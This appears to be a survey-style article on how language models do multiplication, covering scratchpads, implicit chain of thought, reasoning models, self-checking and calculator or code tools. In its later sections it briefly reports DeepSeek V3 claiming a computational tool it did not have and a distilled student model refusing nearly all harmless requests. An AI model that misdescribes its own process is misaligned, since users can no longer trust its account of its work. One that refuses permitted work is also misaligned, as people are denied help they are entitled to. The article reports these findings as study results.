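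Mistakes in products also look different from mistakes in sums. Bolton and colleagues found that the carry-potential model fit Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products worse than a flat line did. Of Qwen3.5-2B's 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit, against about 44% by chance. This could happen if the network stores parity separately, as on a 2-step circle, and keeps it when it loses the exact digit. But the effect was weaker in a smaller Qwen3.5 model (69.5%) and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it may be a feature of Qwen rather than of multiplication. In the two highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one, as in long sums.

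### Why ordinary training gets stuck

Bai and colleagues obtained the University of Chicago result of under 1% accuracy on four-digit products by training networks from scratch on 80,800 such products, with the units digit written first. The two-layer network that saw only questions and answers still got about 81% of individual digits right. Sixty passes through the data did not improve on this, and a 12-layer network did no better. The two-layer network quickly learned the units, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds, but its error stopped falling on the four digits in between.

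Bai and colleagues compared the network that fails at multiplication with one of the same size that succeeds, thanks to a training method called implicit chain of thought. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes the version they used. For 12 × 34, the training text first includes the steps 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. The steps are then deleted a little at a time from the left, with more training after each cut, until only the question and the answer remain. The cuts made training unstable, so Deng and colleagues reset part of the training algorithm after each one and sometimes deleted a few extra tokens at random to prepare the model for the next stage.

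With this method GPT-2 Small, a model of 117 million parameters, got 99% of nine-digit by nine-digit products right without writing any steps. With ordinary training it got 0%. Writing the steps out gave 100% but was 11 times slower. The model could not absorb all the steps for 11-digit products. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier variant, which trained a model to imitate the hidden states of one that writes out its steps. This raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit products from 2% to 96%.

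Bai and colleagues deleted eight tokens of working at each pass through the data, and after 13 passes their two-layer network got all 1,000 test products right. They then changed one operand digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The middle digits responded to all the operand digits they depend on in the successful network, but some of those links were missing in the network that failed to learn multiplication. The running sum was also much easier to recover from the successful network's hidden states.

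The attention heads of the successful network form a tree-like pattern. In the first layer, each head attends to two digits, one from each operand, and stores information about their product in the hidden state of the current token. In the second layer, the heads attend to the few earlier tokens that hold the products needed for the next digit. Suppose the network is about to write the hundreds digit of 4,829 × 6,153, which needs 8×3, 2×5 and 9×1 plus the carry from the tens. The second layer attends to the 3 in the second operand, where the first layer has stored information about 8×3, and to the 1, where it has stored information about 2×5 and 9×1. It also attends to the units digit of the answer, which holds information about 2×3 and 9×5, which contribute to the carry. The first layer therefore stores some of the information needed for later digits while the network is still reading the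 question.

If the network was missing the running sum, training it to produce that sum should help. Bai and colleagues attached a small extra output to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum at each digit of the answer, alongside the usual objective. For the running example, the targets would be 27, 53, 48, 112, 72, 94, 40 and 46. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps, and its attention heads formed a similar tree.

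Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit products, and the failure comes from training. But the remedy applies only to multiplication. The experiment also used only operands of the same length, so it provides no evidence about longer ones.

### Ordinary training does not always fail

Other researchers have trained networks on products without any written steps and got very different results:

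| Study | Network | Training examples | How the answer is written | Operands | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 or 12 layers | 80,800 | Units first | 4 digits | Under 1% |
| Deng, Choi and Shieber | GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 808,000 | Units first | 4 digits | 29% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers | 1 million | Leading digit first | 4 digits | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers | 1 million | Leading digit first, spaces between digits | 4 digits | 89% |
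| Qiu and colleagues | 1 layer | 320,000 | Units first | 5 digits | 0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Several layers | 320,000 | Leading digit first | 5 digits | 79.1% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Several layers | 320,000 | Units first | 5 digits | 99.9% |

The figures in the last row are hard to reconcile with those in the first, since Bai and colleagues also wrote the units first and tried 12 layers. The amount of data may explain part of the gap, but nobody has run the two set-ups side by side. Deng, Choi and Shieber also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on four-digit products and 90% on five-digit ones after ordinary training. GPT-5.5 also scored near-perfectly on four-digit products without reasoning. The result of Bai and colleagues is best read as a failure of small networks trained on limited data, which larger models, more data or a better format can avoid.

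Work by Satariyan and colleagues suggests why the format matters. Without spaces, the hidden state of each digit has to both represent that digit and prepare the next one. A space has no value of its own, so the network can use its hidden state just to prepare the next digit. They found that the hidden state at each space held the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. When they copied the hidden state for the thousands digit from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10, the digit changed to match in 84% of cases. The remaining cases were almost always off by one.

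They have not yet tested whether this is why spaces help. They trained the version without spaces only once, and the three runs with spaces ranged from 78% to 89%.

### Does the difficulty belong to multiplication?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the need to combine distant digits comes from writing the operands as one line of text and processing them with a network that has a fixed number of layers. The usual explanation is that multiplication itself requires it, but a child doing long multiplication never looks at more than a couple of digits and a carry at once.

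To show this, Wei arranges binary multiplication on a grid where each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. Each cell starts with the product of one bit of the first number and one bit of the second, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. At every step, the values move one cell diagonally towards the first column. Each cell in that column divides its value by 2, keeps the remainder and passes the quotient to the cell below as a carry. For 5 × 7, the first column holds the binary form of 35 after six steps.

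Wei then trained a network of 321 parameters to learn this rule from examples. The network is a neural cellular automaton, which repeatedly applies one small calculation to every cell and its neighbours. Training on single steps from numbers of 2 to 6 bits took 15 seconds. The network rounded its values to whole numbers after every step so that small errors could not build up. It then got every test product right at lengths of up to 4,096 bits, or 2,467 decimal digits. Wei tested only 50 pairs at each length above 16 bits, so a perfect score at any one length rules out only error rates above about 6%.

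Five other networks, including three transformers (the design behind language models), started from the same grid and failed on longer numbers. The transformers learned to predict single steps perfectly but gave wrong results when they had to apply one step after another.

Wei's experiment shows that a learned network can multiply binary numbers far longer than those it trained on using only local steps. It is weaker evidence about multiplication in general. The grid already contains every product of two bits, so the network only has to learn to line them up and add them. Wei did not test decimal numbers and expects their carries to need a more elaborate encoding. The method also needs more computation than a transformer as the numbers grow, because it updates the whole grid at every step.

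The top digits of a product still depend on distant digits of the operands, whatever the layout. On the grid, that information travels one cell at a time, so the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, reaching 4,106 steps for 4,096 bits. A language model that answers at once cannot add layers for longer operands. Wei agrees that the long-range dependency is real in this case, and Bai and colleagues found that the network must learn to collect distant digits within a few layers. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more forward passes to work with.

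## What does writing out the steps add?

Writing out the steps lets a model spread the 20 single-digit products in 74,829 × 6,153, and their carries, over many forward passes instead of as few as three for a direct answer. Baherwani and colleagues report that most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right without reasoning, but that even the most advanced models can't do five-digit products without writing out steps.

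### Tokens as memory

The written text serves as memory. Once a carry is in it, later passes can look it up, and each pass has only a small job to do. Here is a scratchpad for one partial product of the running example, 74,829 × 6:

| Position | Digit | Digit × 6 | Plus carry | Write | New carry | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (units) | 9 | 54 | 54 + 0 = 54 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 + 5 = 17 | 7 | 1 | 74 |
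| 3 | 8 | 48 | 48 + 1 = 49 | 9 | 4 | 974 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 + 4 = 28 | 8 | 2 | 8974 |
| 5 | 7 | 42 | 42 + 2 = 44 | 4 | 4 | 48974 |
| End | | | | 4 | | 448974 |

A model writes each row as a line of text, such as "digit 3 is 8, 8 × 6 = 48, plus carry 1 is 49, write 9, carry 4". It needs only the 8, the 6 and the carry from the previous line to produce this. The 6 stands for 6,000, so the model appends three zeros to get 448,974,000. The whole product takes three more scratchpads like this one and three additions.

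A written carry is also exact, unlike the continuous one that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B's hidden states. To write a token, the model must choose one digit, and Nye, Andreassen and colleagues suggested in *Show Your Work* (2021) that this keeps small errors from building up.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether models use the steps they write. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to multiply with written steps, then changed one number in the middle of its working. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8,493 × 7 = 59,451, the model went on to write 59,471, which is what the new carry implies. It ignored some changes, most often when one of the numbers was 0 or 1, where it seemed to copy the other operand without using the carry.

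The wording of the steps matters much less than the numbers in them. When Zhu and colleagues removed every token that was neither a number nor a symbol, the model still did well, and sometimes did better than with the full steps. Accuracy on multiplication also stayed almost the same when they packed the result of each small step into a single token that a person could not read.

Extra tokens can help even when they contain nothing useful. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes an experiment in which models solved complex problems after writing only dots. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler tokens placed after the question made Claude Opus 4.5 better at four-digit products. The same filler had no effect before the question, presumably because the network can't start calculating until it has read the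 operands.

### From scratchpads to prompts

In December 2021, Nye and colleagues introduced the scratchpad as a way to train models on long addition. They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers up to eight digits long, with each column and carry written out. Above a certain size, these models learned the task, while models trained only on the answers failed at every size.

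The gain seems to come from writing the steps while answering, rather than from the extra information in the training data. Nye and colleagues tested this by taking models trained with the scratchpad and training them further to answer directly. The scratchpad training gave these models no significant benefit. Deng, Choi and Shieber later got models to keep the skill without writing the steps, but they had to remove the steps gradually during training.

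Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022) that a large model may need no extra training to benefit from writing out the steps. When the prompt included eight solved examples with the reasoning written out, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best result up to then on *GSM8K*, ahead of a fine-tuned GPT-3 that used a separate checker. GSM8K consists of word problems, so this is little evidence of how well the method works for long multiplication.

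In July 2023, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, measured how much the format of the steps matters. They trained a network of 10.6 million parameters from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits, and compared four formats:

| Format | What the network writes for 128 + 367 | Examples needed for 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | Never reached; just over 85% with 10,000 |
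| Reversed | 594 | More than 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | Every step in full, with the digits still to add, then 495 | 1,000 |

More detailed scratchpads needed fewer training examples, though each example was longer. The choice of steps also mattered. For subtraction, Lee and colleagues tried a scratchpad that first compared the two numbers and swapped them if the second was larger, as a person would. This did considerably worse than a scratchpad that subtracted column by column and corrected a negative result at the end (128 − 367 becomes −300 + 61 = −239). Most of the errors came from the comparison, and the later steps were usually right, so a scratchpad helps only if the network can do each of its steps.

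*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found a similar pattern for sums of four three-digit numbers. A network trained on bare answers needed about 60,000 training iterations. Adding a scratchpad that grouped the digits by place value before the answer cut this to 10,000. For 811 + 856 + 239 + 313, the groups were 8, 8, 2, 3 (hundreds), 1, 5, 3, 1 (tens) and 1, 6, 9, 3 (units). Also writing out the group totals (21 hundreds, 10 tens and 19 units) cut the training to 1,000 iterations.

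### Teaching the parts of long multiplication

If each step has to be easy, a natural idea is to teach the steps separately first. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, did this with Llama 3.2, a model of 3 billion parameters, in four stages:

| Stage | Skill | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply two digits, and add a carry | 1,100 | 99.8% |
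| 2 | Pick out a given digit of a number | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 3 | Attach digits to the left of a number | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| 4 | Multiply a four- to six-digit number by one digit, with every step written out | 2,000 | 42.1% |

The first three accuracies were measured after stage 3. The last stage used 1,800 examples for training and the other 200 for testing. The same model trained without the first three stages got 13.5%, so learning the parts first roughly tripled its accuracy. All the training took less than two hours on one graphics chip.

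The final accuracy of 42.1% is still low for a task that covers only one row of long multiplication. Multiplying a five-digit number by one digit uses each skill about five times, so at the error rates in the table the model would have got about 91% of the products right. Most of the failures must therefore come from putting the steps together, such as losing track of the next digit. Written steps can give much higher accuracy, since the smaller Qwen model of Zhu and colleagues was almost always right on products of several digits.

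### Predicting mistakes from the digits

Longer operands need more steps, and each step is a chance to go wrong. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* tests how well a simple count of digits predicts the result. Its measure of difficulty, the arithmetic load, is

load = (total digits in both operands) × (digits that are not zero)

The running example has nine digits, none of them zero, so its load is 9 × 9 = 81. The problem 74,829 × 6,000 also has nine digits, but only six are nonzero, so its load is 9 × 6 = 54. Its load is lower because multiplying by zero takes almost no work. The number of products of two nonzero digits is never more than a quarter of the load. The running example has 20 such products, and a quarter of its load is 20.25.

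The benchmark has 10,000 products, each presented as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, who built it, fitted a curve for each model that gives the chance of a right answer at each load. These are the results for typed numerals, with the accuracy that each curve predicts for the running example:

| Model | Load at which accuracy falls to 50% | Variation explained (R²) | Predicted accuracy at load 81 |
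|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 74 | 0.38 | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 0.52 | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 0.64 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 0.58 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 0.63 | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 51 | 0.56 | 3% |

The load usually explains more than half of the variation in whether answers are right, but less than 40% for Qwen3-VL 235B. It ignores carries, which also affect difficulty. Accuracy can fall steeply as the load rises. GPT-5.4's curve predicts 91% accuracy for 74,829 × 6,000 and 12% for 74,829 × 6,153.

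The form of the question mattered less than the load. Models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form, even when they got the multiplication wrong. Images of numbers written as words hurt performance most consistently, lowering Grok 4.20's halfway point from 70 to 51. Audio did not consistently hurt performance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes at loads of up to 100. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each form of question, while the others took minutes. In further tests, its accuracy started to fall at a load of about 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers. Writing out long working seems to greatly increase the load a model can handle, but not to remove the limit.

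### Which procedure do models favor?

A model can break up a product in several ways. The column method works digit by digit, as in the scratchpad above. Decomposition splits an operand into parts, so that 99 × 40 becomes 90 × 40 + 9 × 40. Rounding starts from a nearby round number and corrects the result, so that 399 × 399 becomes 400 × 400 − 400 − 400 + 1.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak tested which of these methods the two Qwen3-VL models were most likely to use by writing short openings for each method and measuring their probability as the start of a reply. Decomposition openings were the most probable on average for both models, with text and with images. This is only weak evidence of a preference, because the three methods were nearly tied on text in the smaller model, and the larger model gave all of them a lower probability than a neutral opening such as "Let me solve this step by step".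 The test also measures only how a reply might begin, and a model that starts by splitting a number may still finish in some other way.

They then trained both models on about 1,000 worked examples of each method and tested them on new problems. In the smaller model's 432 comparisons, one answer changed from wrong to right and 113 from right to wrong. For the larger model, the numbers were 4 and 117. The damage may come from pushing a model into an unfamiliar style rather than from taking away its choice of method, because training on examples that imitated only the layout of worked solutions, with no particular method, also did much more harm than good.

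### How reasoning models differ

A prompted model imitates the steps in its examples, while a reasoning model is trained largely by reinforcement learning. In this method, software scores the model's own replies and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. For arithmetic, the score can depend only on whether the final answer is right. Nye and colleagues proposed something similar in 2021, with a reward that also decreased as the scratchpad got longer.

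*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no worked examples. The model's replies grew longer during training, and at one stage it began to stop partway through and reconsider its approach. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on written reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language.

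Multiplication helps explain why replies get longer during reinforcement learning. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies models that saw some written-out long multiplications in pretraining. These models sometimes give short guesses, which are almost never right, and sometimes long workings, which almost always are. A random guess at the product of two five-digit numbers has about a one in ten billion chance of being right. Rewarding only right answers therefore favors long replies, so accuracy and length rise together. This works only if pretraining has already taught the model something about the task.

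Reasoning models also check their own work. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied this in networks of 1 to 16 million parameters. Each step of their multiplication removes one digit of an operand and adds the partial product to a running total:

- 74,829 × 6,153 + 0
- 74,829 × 6,150 + 224,487
- 74,829 × 6,100 + 3,965,937
- 74,829 × 6,000 + 11,448,837
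- 74,829 × 0 + 460,422,837

After each step, the network labels it right or wrong, then discards and retries any step it labels wrong. Yu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited attempts, checking improves accuracy exactly when the rate of rejecting right steps and the rate of accepting wrong ones add up to less than 1, which means the checker only has to be better than guessing.

Suppose each of the four steps is right 90% of the time. Without checking, the product is right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. If a checker rejects 10% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones, then 81% of attempts are right and accepted, and 3% are wrong and accepted. An accepted step is therefore right 0.81/0.84 = 96.4% of the time, and the product is right 0.964⁴ = 86% of the time. If the checker instead rejects 80% of right steps, the product is right only 54% of the time, which is worse than without checking.

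Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes a model better at checking its work. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on arithmetic and separated skill at producing an answer from skill at judging when to keep or revise it. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the judgement. They also cite evidence that models trained only to imitate reflective text write phrases such as "Let me recheck" but correct a wrong answer just 3–5% of the time.

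Yu and colleagues found much less improvement in their small networks. After reinforcement learning, the networks rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they had become more lenient but no better at telling right steps from wrong ones. Their accuracy rose on numbers of the lengths they had trained on but hardly changed on longer ones. These networks do not use ordinary language and are thousands of times smaller than a commercial model, so both results may be correct.

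### How written working goes wrong

Later steps rely on earlier ones, so a wrong digit spreads. Suppose the scratchpad above recorded the first carry as 4 instead of 5. Even if every later step were done correctly, the second row would become 12 + 4 = 16, the partial product 448,964 and the final answer 460,412,837.

Checking steps one at a time limits this problem, but the checks have to be very accurate. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a procedure that keeps the first version of each step that passes a check. For at least a 95% chance of getting all 100 steps right, no more than about 0.05% of the accepted steps can be wrong. Allowing more retries makes the procedure less likely to run out of attempts, but doesn't lower that error rate.

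Arithmetic mistakes are also hard to spot, because a wrong running total looks like any other number, whereas a wrong entry in a Sudoku grid breaks a visible rule. Yu and colleagues point out that a model can find a wrong total only by repeating the earlier steps. Letting their networks go back to earlier steps helped with Sudoku but not with multiplication.

A model can also lose its place and read the same digit twice, omit a partial product or shift one by the wrong number of zeros. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak examined the wrong answers of their retrained models and found that omitted partial products were the recurring error. They found no dropped carries. In the running example, leaving out the line for the 1 in 6,153 gives 452,939,937, which is 7,482,900 too low. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that scratchpads grow with the calculation and that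 long ones are hard to use reliably.

Written steps can also exceed the token limit. Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers involves 400 single-digit products, and two 100-digit numbers involve 10,000. At just four tokens each, those 10,000 products would take 40,000 tokens, more than the 32,768 that Mohsenvand allowed. Nye and colleagues had a limit of 512 tokens and left out problems that needed more. Ben Slama and Armetta's Llama model often stopped before finishing, so they used software to prompt it to continue, up to ten times.

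Finally, a model may reach the right answer and then change it. If a model gets a product right 80% of the time and starts again after a correct attempt, the new answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that each maths problem has a best range of reasoning length for DeepSeek-R1, and that accuracy is substantially lower beyond it. Needless revision may be one reason, but a model also tends to write more when it is stuck. Repeated attempts also help some models more than others. Liu and colleagues gave eight reasoning models 32 tries at each of a set of sums and products, and models with similar accuracy on the first try differed widely in how many problems they eventually solved.

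## What happens when a model calls a calculator or runs code?

A tool call replaces many written steps with one short request, and the multiplication is then as reliable as the software that does it. Most remaining mistakes happen when the model doesn't make the request, asks for the wrong calculation or copies a digit wrongly.

### One call, step by step

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
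|---|---|---|
| Description | The prompt explains how to request a calculator | Developer |
| Decision | The model starts a request instead of an answer | Model |
| Operands | The model writes 74829 * 6153 and a marker that ends the request | Model |
| Pause | The software detects the marker and stops running the network | Software |
| Execution | A calculator or a Python program multiplies the numbers | Software |
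| Return | The software adds 460422837 to the text | Software |
| Answer | The model writes 460,422,837 in its reply | Model |

The tool's description is ordinary text. For example, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, told their models to write the word CALCULATOR, a colon and an arithmetic expression. They also told the models that the expression could contain numbers, fractions, parentheses and the four basic operators.

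Whether the model calls the calculator depends on very few tokens, often just one. In the running example, one candidate for the next token opens a calculator request, and another, 460, begins a direct answer. If the software picks 460, the model starts answering without the calculator.

The model then has to write the operands in a form that the software accepts. Python treats the commas in 74,829 * 6,153 as separators, so it returns three values instead of one product: 74, 4974 (829 × 6) and 153. The model also has to get the digits right. If it writes 74892 instead of 74829, the software correctly multiplies the wrong number and returns 460,810,476.

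A tool call pauses the usual loop of one forward pass per token. *CALC-X and CALCFORMERS* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) describes a format in which the request sits between two tags, and the closing tag triggers the calculator. The software inserts the result between another pair of tags and restarts the loop. The result is then part of the text, and the network processes it in the same way as the question.

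The model can still make a mistake at the last step, when it copies the result into its reply. Some designs leave this step out. Strauss and colleagues had the software use the calculator's result as the final answer.

### Calculator annotations and programs

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the GSM8K word problems, describes an early calculator design. The worked solutions contain calculator annotations, which are short calculations such as 48/2=24 placed between double angle brackets. Hard-coded rules and a fine-tuned model, rather than human contractors, added the annotations. This process missed some lines but rarely added incorrect annotations.

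During training, the model learned to predict the annotations like any other text. When the trained model solved a new problem, software checked for an equals sign inside the brackets, evaluated the expression in Python and inserted the result in place of whatever the model would have written next. For the running example, the model would write 74829*6153= and the software would fill in 460422837. If the expression caused an error or took too long, the model filled in the number itself, and a reader would see the same kind of annotation.

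In November 2022, two groups had models write whole programs. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The prompt contained a few solved problems, each with its solution written as a short Python program. In one problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the task is to find how much money she has left. The program stores 23, 5 and 3 under descriptive names, multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23. Codex wrote a similar program for each new question, and Python ran it to get the answer. This gave 72.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 65.6% for chain of thought with the same model.

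About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the arithmetic is easy. Gao and colleagues made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with chain of thought and 5.0% with direct answering, while the programs still got 61.2% right. To check whether the large numbers had confused the reasoning, they compared chain-of-thought replies to 25 questions in both versions. The reasoning was nearly identical for 16 of the questions, so the arithmetic was the main problem.

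Accuracy with the programs still fell 11 points, although Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as exactly as single-digit ones. Codex may have written worse programs for these questions, or some questions may have stopped making sense with a huge number in them.

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea, mostly with Codex, on five sets of word problems and three sets of financial questions. Programs beat chain of thought by about 12% on average.

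### How Toolformer chose its training examples

In these program experiments, the prompt showed the model exactly how to use the tool for the task at hand. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model that would call tools without such examples. They started from GPT-J, one of the models whose addition Kantamneni and Tegmark later studied, and used it to create its own training data. Given a few examples, GPT-J inserted possible calls into ordinary web pages, and software ran them. A call stayed in the training data only if its result made the text after it easier to predict:

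keep the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the next five tokens when given the call and its result, with the nearest tokens counting most. L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. The threshold τ sets how far L⁺ must fall below L⁻.

Suppose a web page says that a warehouse with 74,829 boxes of 6,153 screws holds 460,422,837 screws. The model's error on the total might be 6.0 with no call, 5.8 with the request alone and 1.0 with both the request and the result. L⁻ is the lower of the two errors without the result, so L⁻ − L⁺ is 5.8 − 1.0 = 4.8, and the call stays if the threshold is 1. Comparing with the request alone makes sure that the result itself is useful.

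Two of GPT-J's proposed calls show how the filter works. A page about Venus described the planet as "1.47 (735 / 499) times hotter" than it should be, and a call dividing 735 by 499 just before the 1.47 scored 1.59. For a medical text that mentioned "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, had nothing to do with the text, and the call scored −0.02.

Schick and colleagues got only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents. Even so, after fine-tuning on the filtered text, GPT-J was more than twice as accurate on three sets of word problems with its calls switched on as with them switched off. With calls on, it also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger.

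Toolformer could make only one call per question, and its training data had no examples in which one call used the result of another. To provide such examples, Kadlčík and colleagues converted seven existing datasets into more than 300,000 worked solutions with calls at each step. In one, a shopper with $32 buys bread and a candy bar (32 − 3 − 2 = 27), spends a third of the rest on a turkey (27/3 = 9) and has $18 left (27 − 9 = 18). Each calculation is a separate call, and the second and third use earlier results.

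Models trained with a calculator were, on average, roughly twice as accurate as identical models trained on the same problems without one. The exception was AQuA-RAT, a multiple-choice set, where two of the three calculator models did no better than their counterparts. The training solutions for that set contained only 1.6 calculator calls on average, so the models used the calculator inconsistently.

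### What the early results have in common

GPT-4 needed only prompting to use code for arithmetic. In GitHub Next's *GPT-4 with Calc*, GPT-4 first wrote code for the calculation without answering the question. Python ran the code, and GPT-4 then wrote the answer using the question, the code and the results. When asked how long something growing at 30% a year takes to double, GPT-4 typically said about 2.53 years without the calculation, but gave the right answer, 2.64, with it.

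The table compares accuracy with and without a tool. For the figures without one, Gao and colleagues used chain of thought, Schick and colleagues used the same model with tool calls switched off, Kadlčík and colleagues used a matching model trained without a calculator, and GitHub Next used plain GPT-4.

| Study | Model | Test | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Codex | GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% |
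| Gao and colleagues | Codex | GSM8K with larger numbers | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Schick and colleagues | GPT-J | ASDiv word problems | 14.8% | 40.4% |
| Schick and colleagues | GPT-J | SVAMP word problems | 6.3% | 29.4% |
| Kadlčík and colleagues | T5, 3 billion parameters | GSM8K | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| GitHub Next | GPT-4 | 153 bare calculations | 50% | 100% |
| GitHub Next | GPT-4 | 2,303 word puzzles | 89% | 94% |

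All these models are old, and current ones would score much higher on the word problems, but the difference between bare calculations and other questions still matters. GPT-4 got every calculation right with Python, but no model got every word problem right, because a calculator does not help a model that sets up the wrong calculation. Date questions also improved only slightly, from seven right out of ten to eight.

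Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use tools without annotated examples, if the training software runs the code the model writes. Rewarding only correct answers should then push the model towards using the tool, just as it favors writing out long working over guessing when there is no tool.

### Skipped calls and miscopied results

A model with a working tool can still get a simple sum wrong. In the Google addition study, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually calculated the sum with a short Python script when it could execute code. Bie and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the model either not using the tool or copying the result wrongly.

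A model is more likely to miscopy a tool's result when the number is longer. The sum of two 100-digit numbers has 100 or 101 digits, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes one digit per token. If it miscopied one digit in 10,000, it would get about 1% of those sums wrong, compared with about 0.1% of nine-digit answers like the one in the running example. Python would be equally accurate on both. Developers can remove the risk of miscopying by having the software put the result directly into the reply.

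A skipped call is harder for a user to spot, because the answer looks the same whether or not any code ran. The model's own account is also unreliable, since DeepSeek V3 mentioned a computational tool it did not have.

### What makes a model call the tool

How often a model calls a calculator depends on its instructions, its training and how the software picks tokens. Toolformer called its calculator on 97.9% of the word problems, but Schick and colleagues had encouraged this by having the software start a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens.

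They measured the effect of that rule on a test of completing factual statements, where the model mostly used a question-answering tool. When the software picked only the most likely token, the model called a tool on 40.3% of the statements, and these tended to be the harder ones. It got 44.3% of the others right without a tool, compared with 34.9% of all the statements when it had no tools. With the ten-token rule, it called a tool on 98.1% of the statements, and its overall accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5%.

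Strauss and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic in November 2026 while studying on-policy distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" on text that the student writes. They generated 6,000 problems with the four basic operations, from sums of two numbers to longer mixed expressions. Under the system prompt, the model could work out the answer itself or call a calculator, but working it out was preferred unless that risked an error. Both models had their private reasoning switched off.

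The teacher, Qwen3-8B, called the calculator in only 7.2% of its replies. Training that compared the two models' probabilities for whole replies led the student, Qwen3-1.7B, to call the calculator for nearly every problem and get nearly all of them right, which was better than its teacher. When training instead compared the probabilities separately for each token, the student used the calculator less and was substantially less accurate.

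Whole-reply training has this effect because it favors openings after which the student and teacher agree. Once a reply starts with a calculator request, both models are almost certain to copy the expression from the question. Written working can continue in many ways, so they disagree more. Strauss and colleagues show that, at each token, whole-reply training acts as if the teacher's probabilities had changed:

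adjusted probability ∝ teacher's probability × e^(−d)

Here d measures how much the student's continuations differ from the teacher's after that token, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the teacher starts a calculator call 7.2% of the time and written working the other 92.8%. If d is 0.1 after a call and 10 after the start of written working, the two products are 0.065 and 0.00004. The student is then trained to call the calculator 99.9% of the time.

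The student had not learned to judge when a calculation was risky. In another experiment, the same kind of training made a student refuse nearly all harmless requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5% of them. This happened because refusals are also short and predictable. In theory, the preference for tool calls should fade with enough training, since the student matches the training target exactly only when it behaves like the teacher.

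Strauss and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 models. Under the original prompt the small Gemma model never called the calculator, so they reworded the instruction about when to use it. The rates for both pairs of models were:

| Model | Role | Replies with a calculator call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Teacher | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Student after whole-reply training | Nearly all |
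| Gemma 3 27B | Teacher | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Student before training | 12.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Student after token-by-token training | Almost none |
| Gemma 3 4B | Student after whole-reply training | Most |

The problems in this experiment already included the numbers and the operations. The student's high accuracy therefore shows that a small model can copy an expression into a calculator request, but it is little evidence of performance on questions where the model has to work out the expression first.

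### When the tool returns a wrong result

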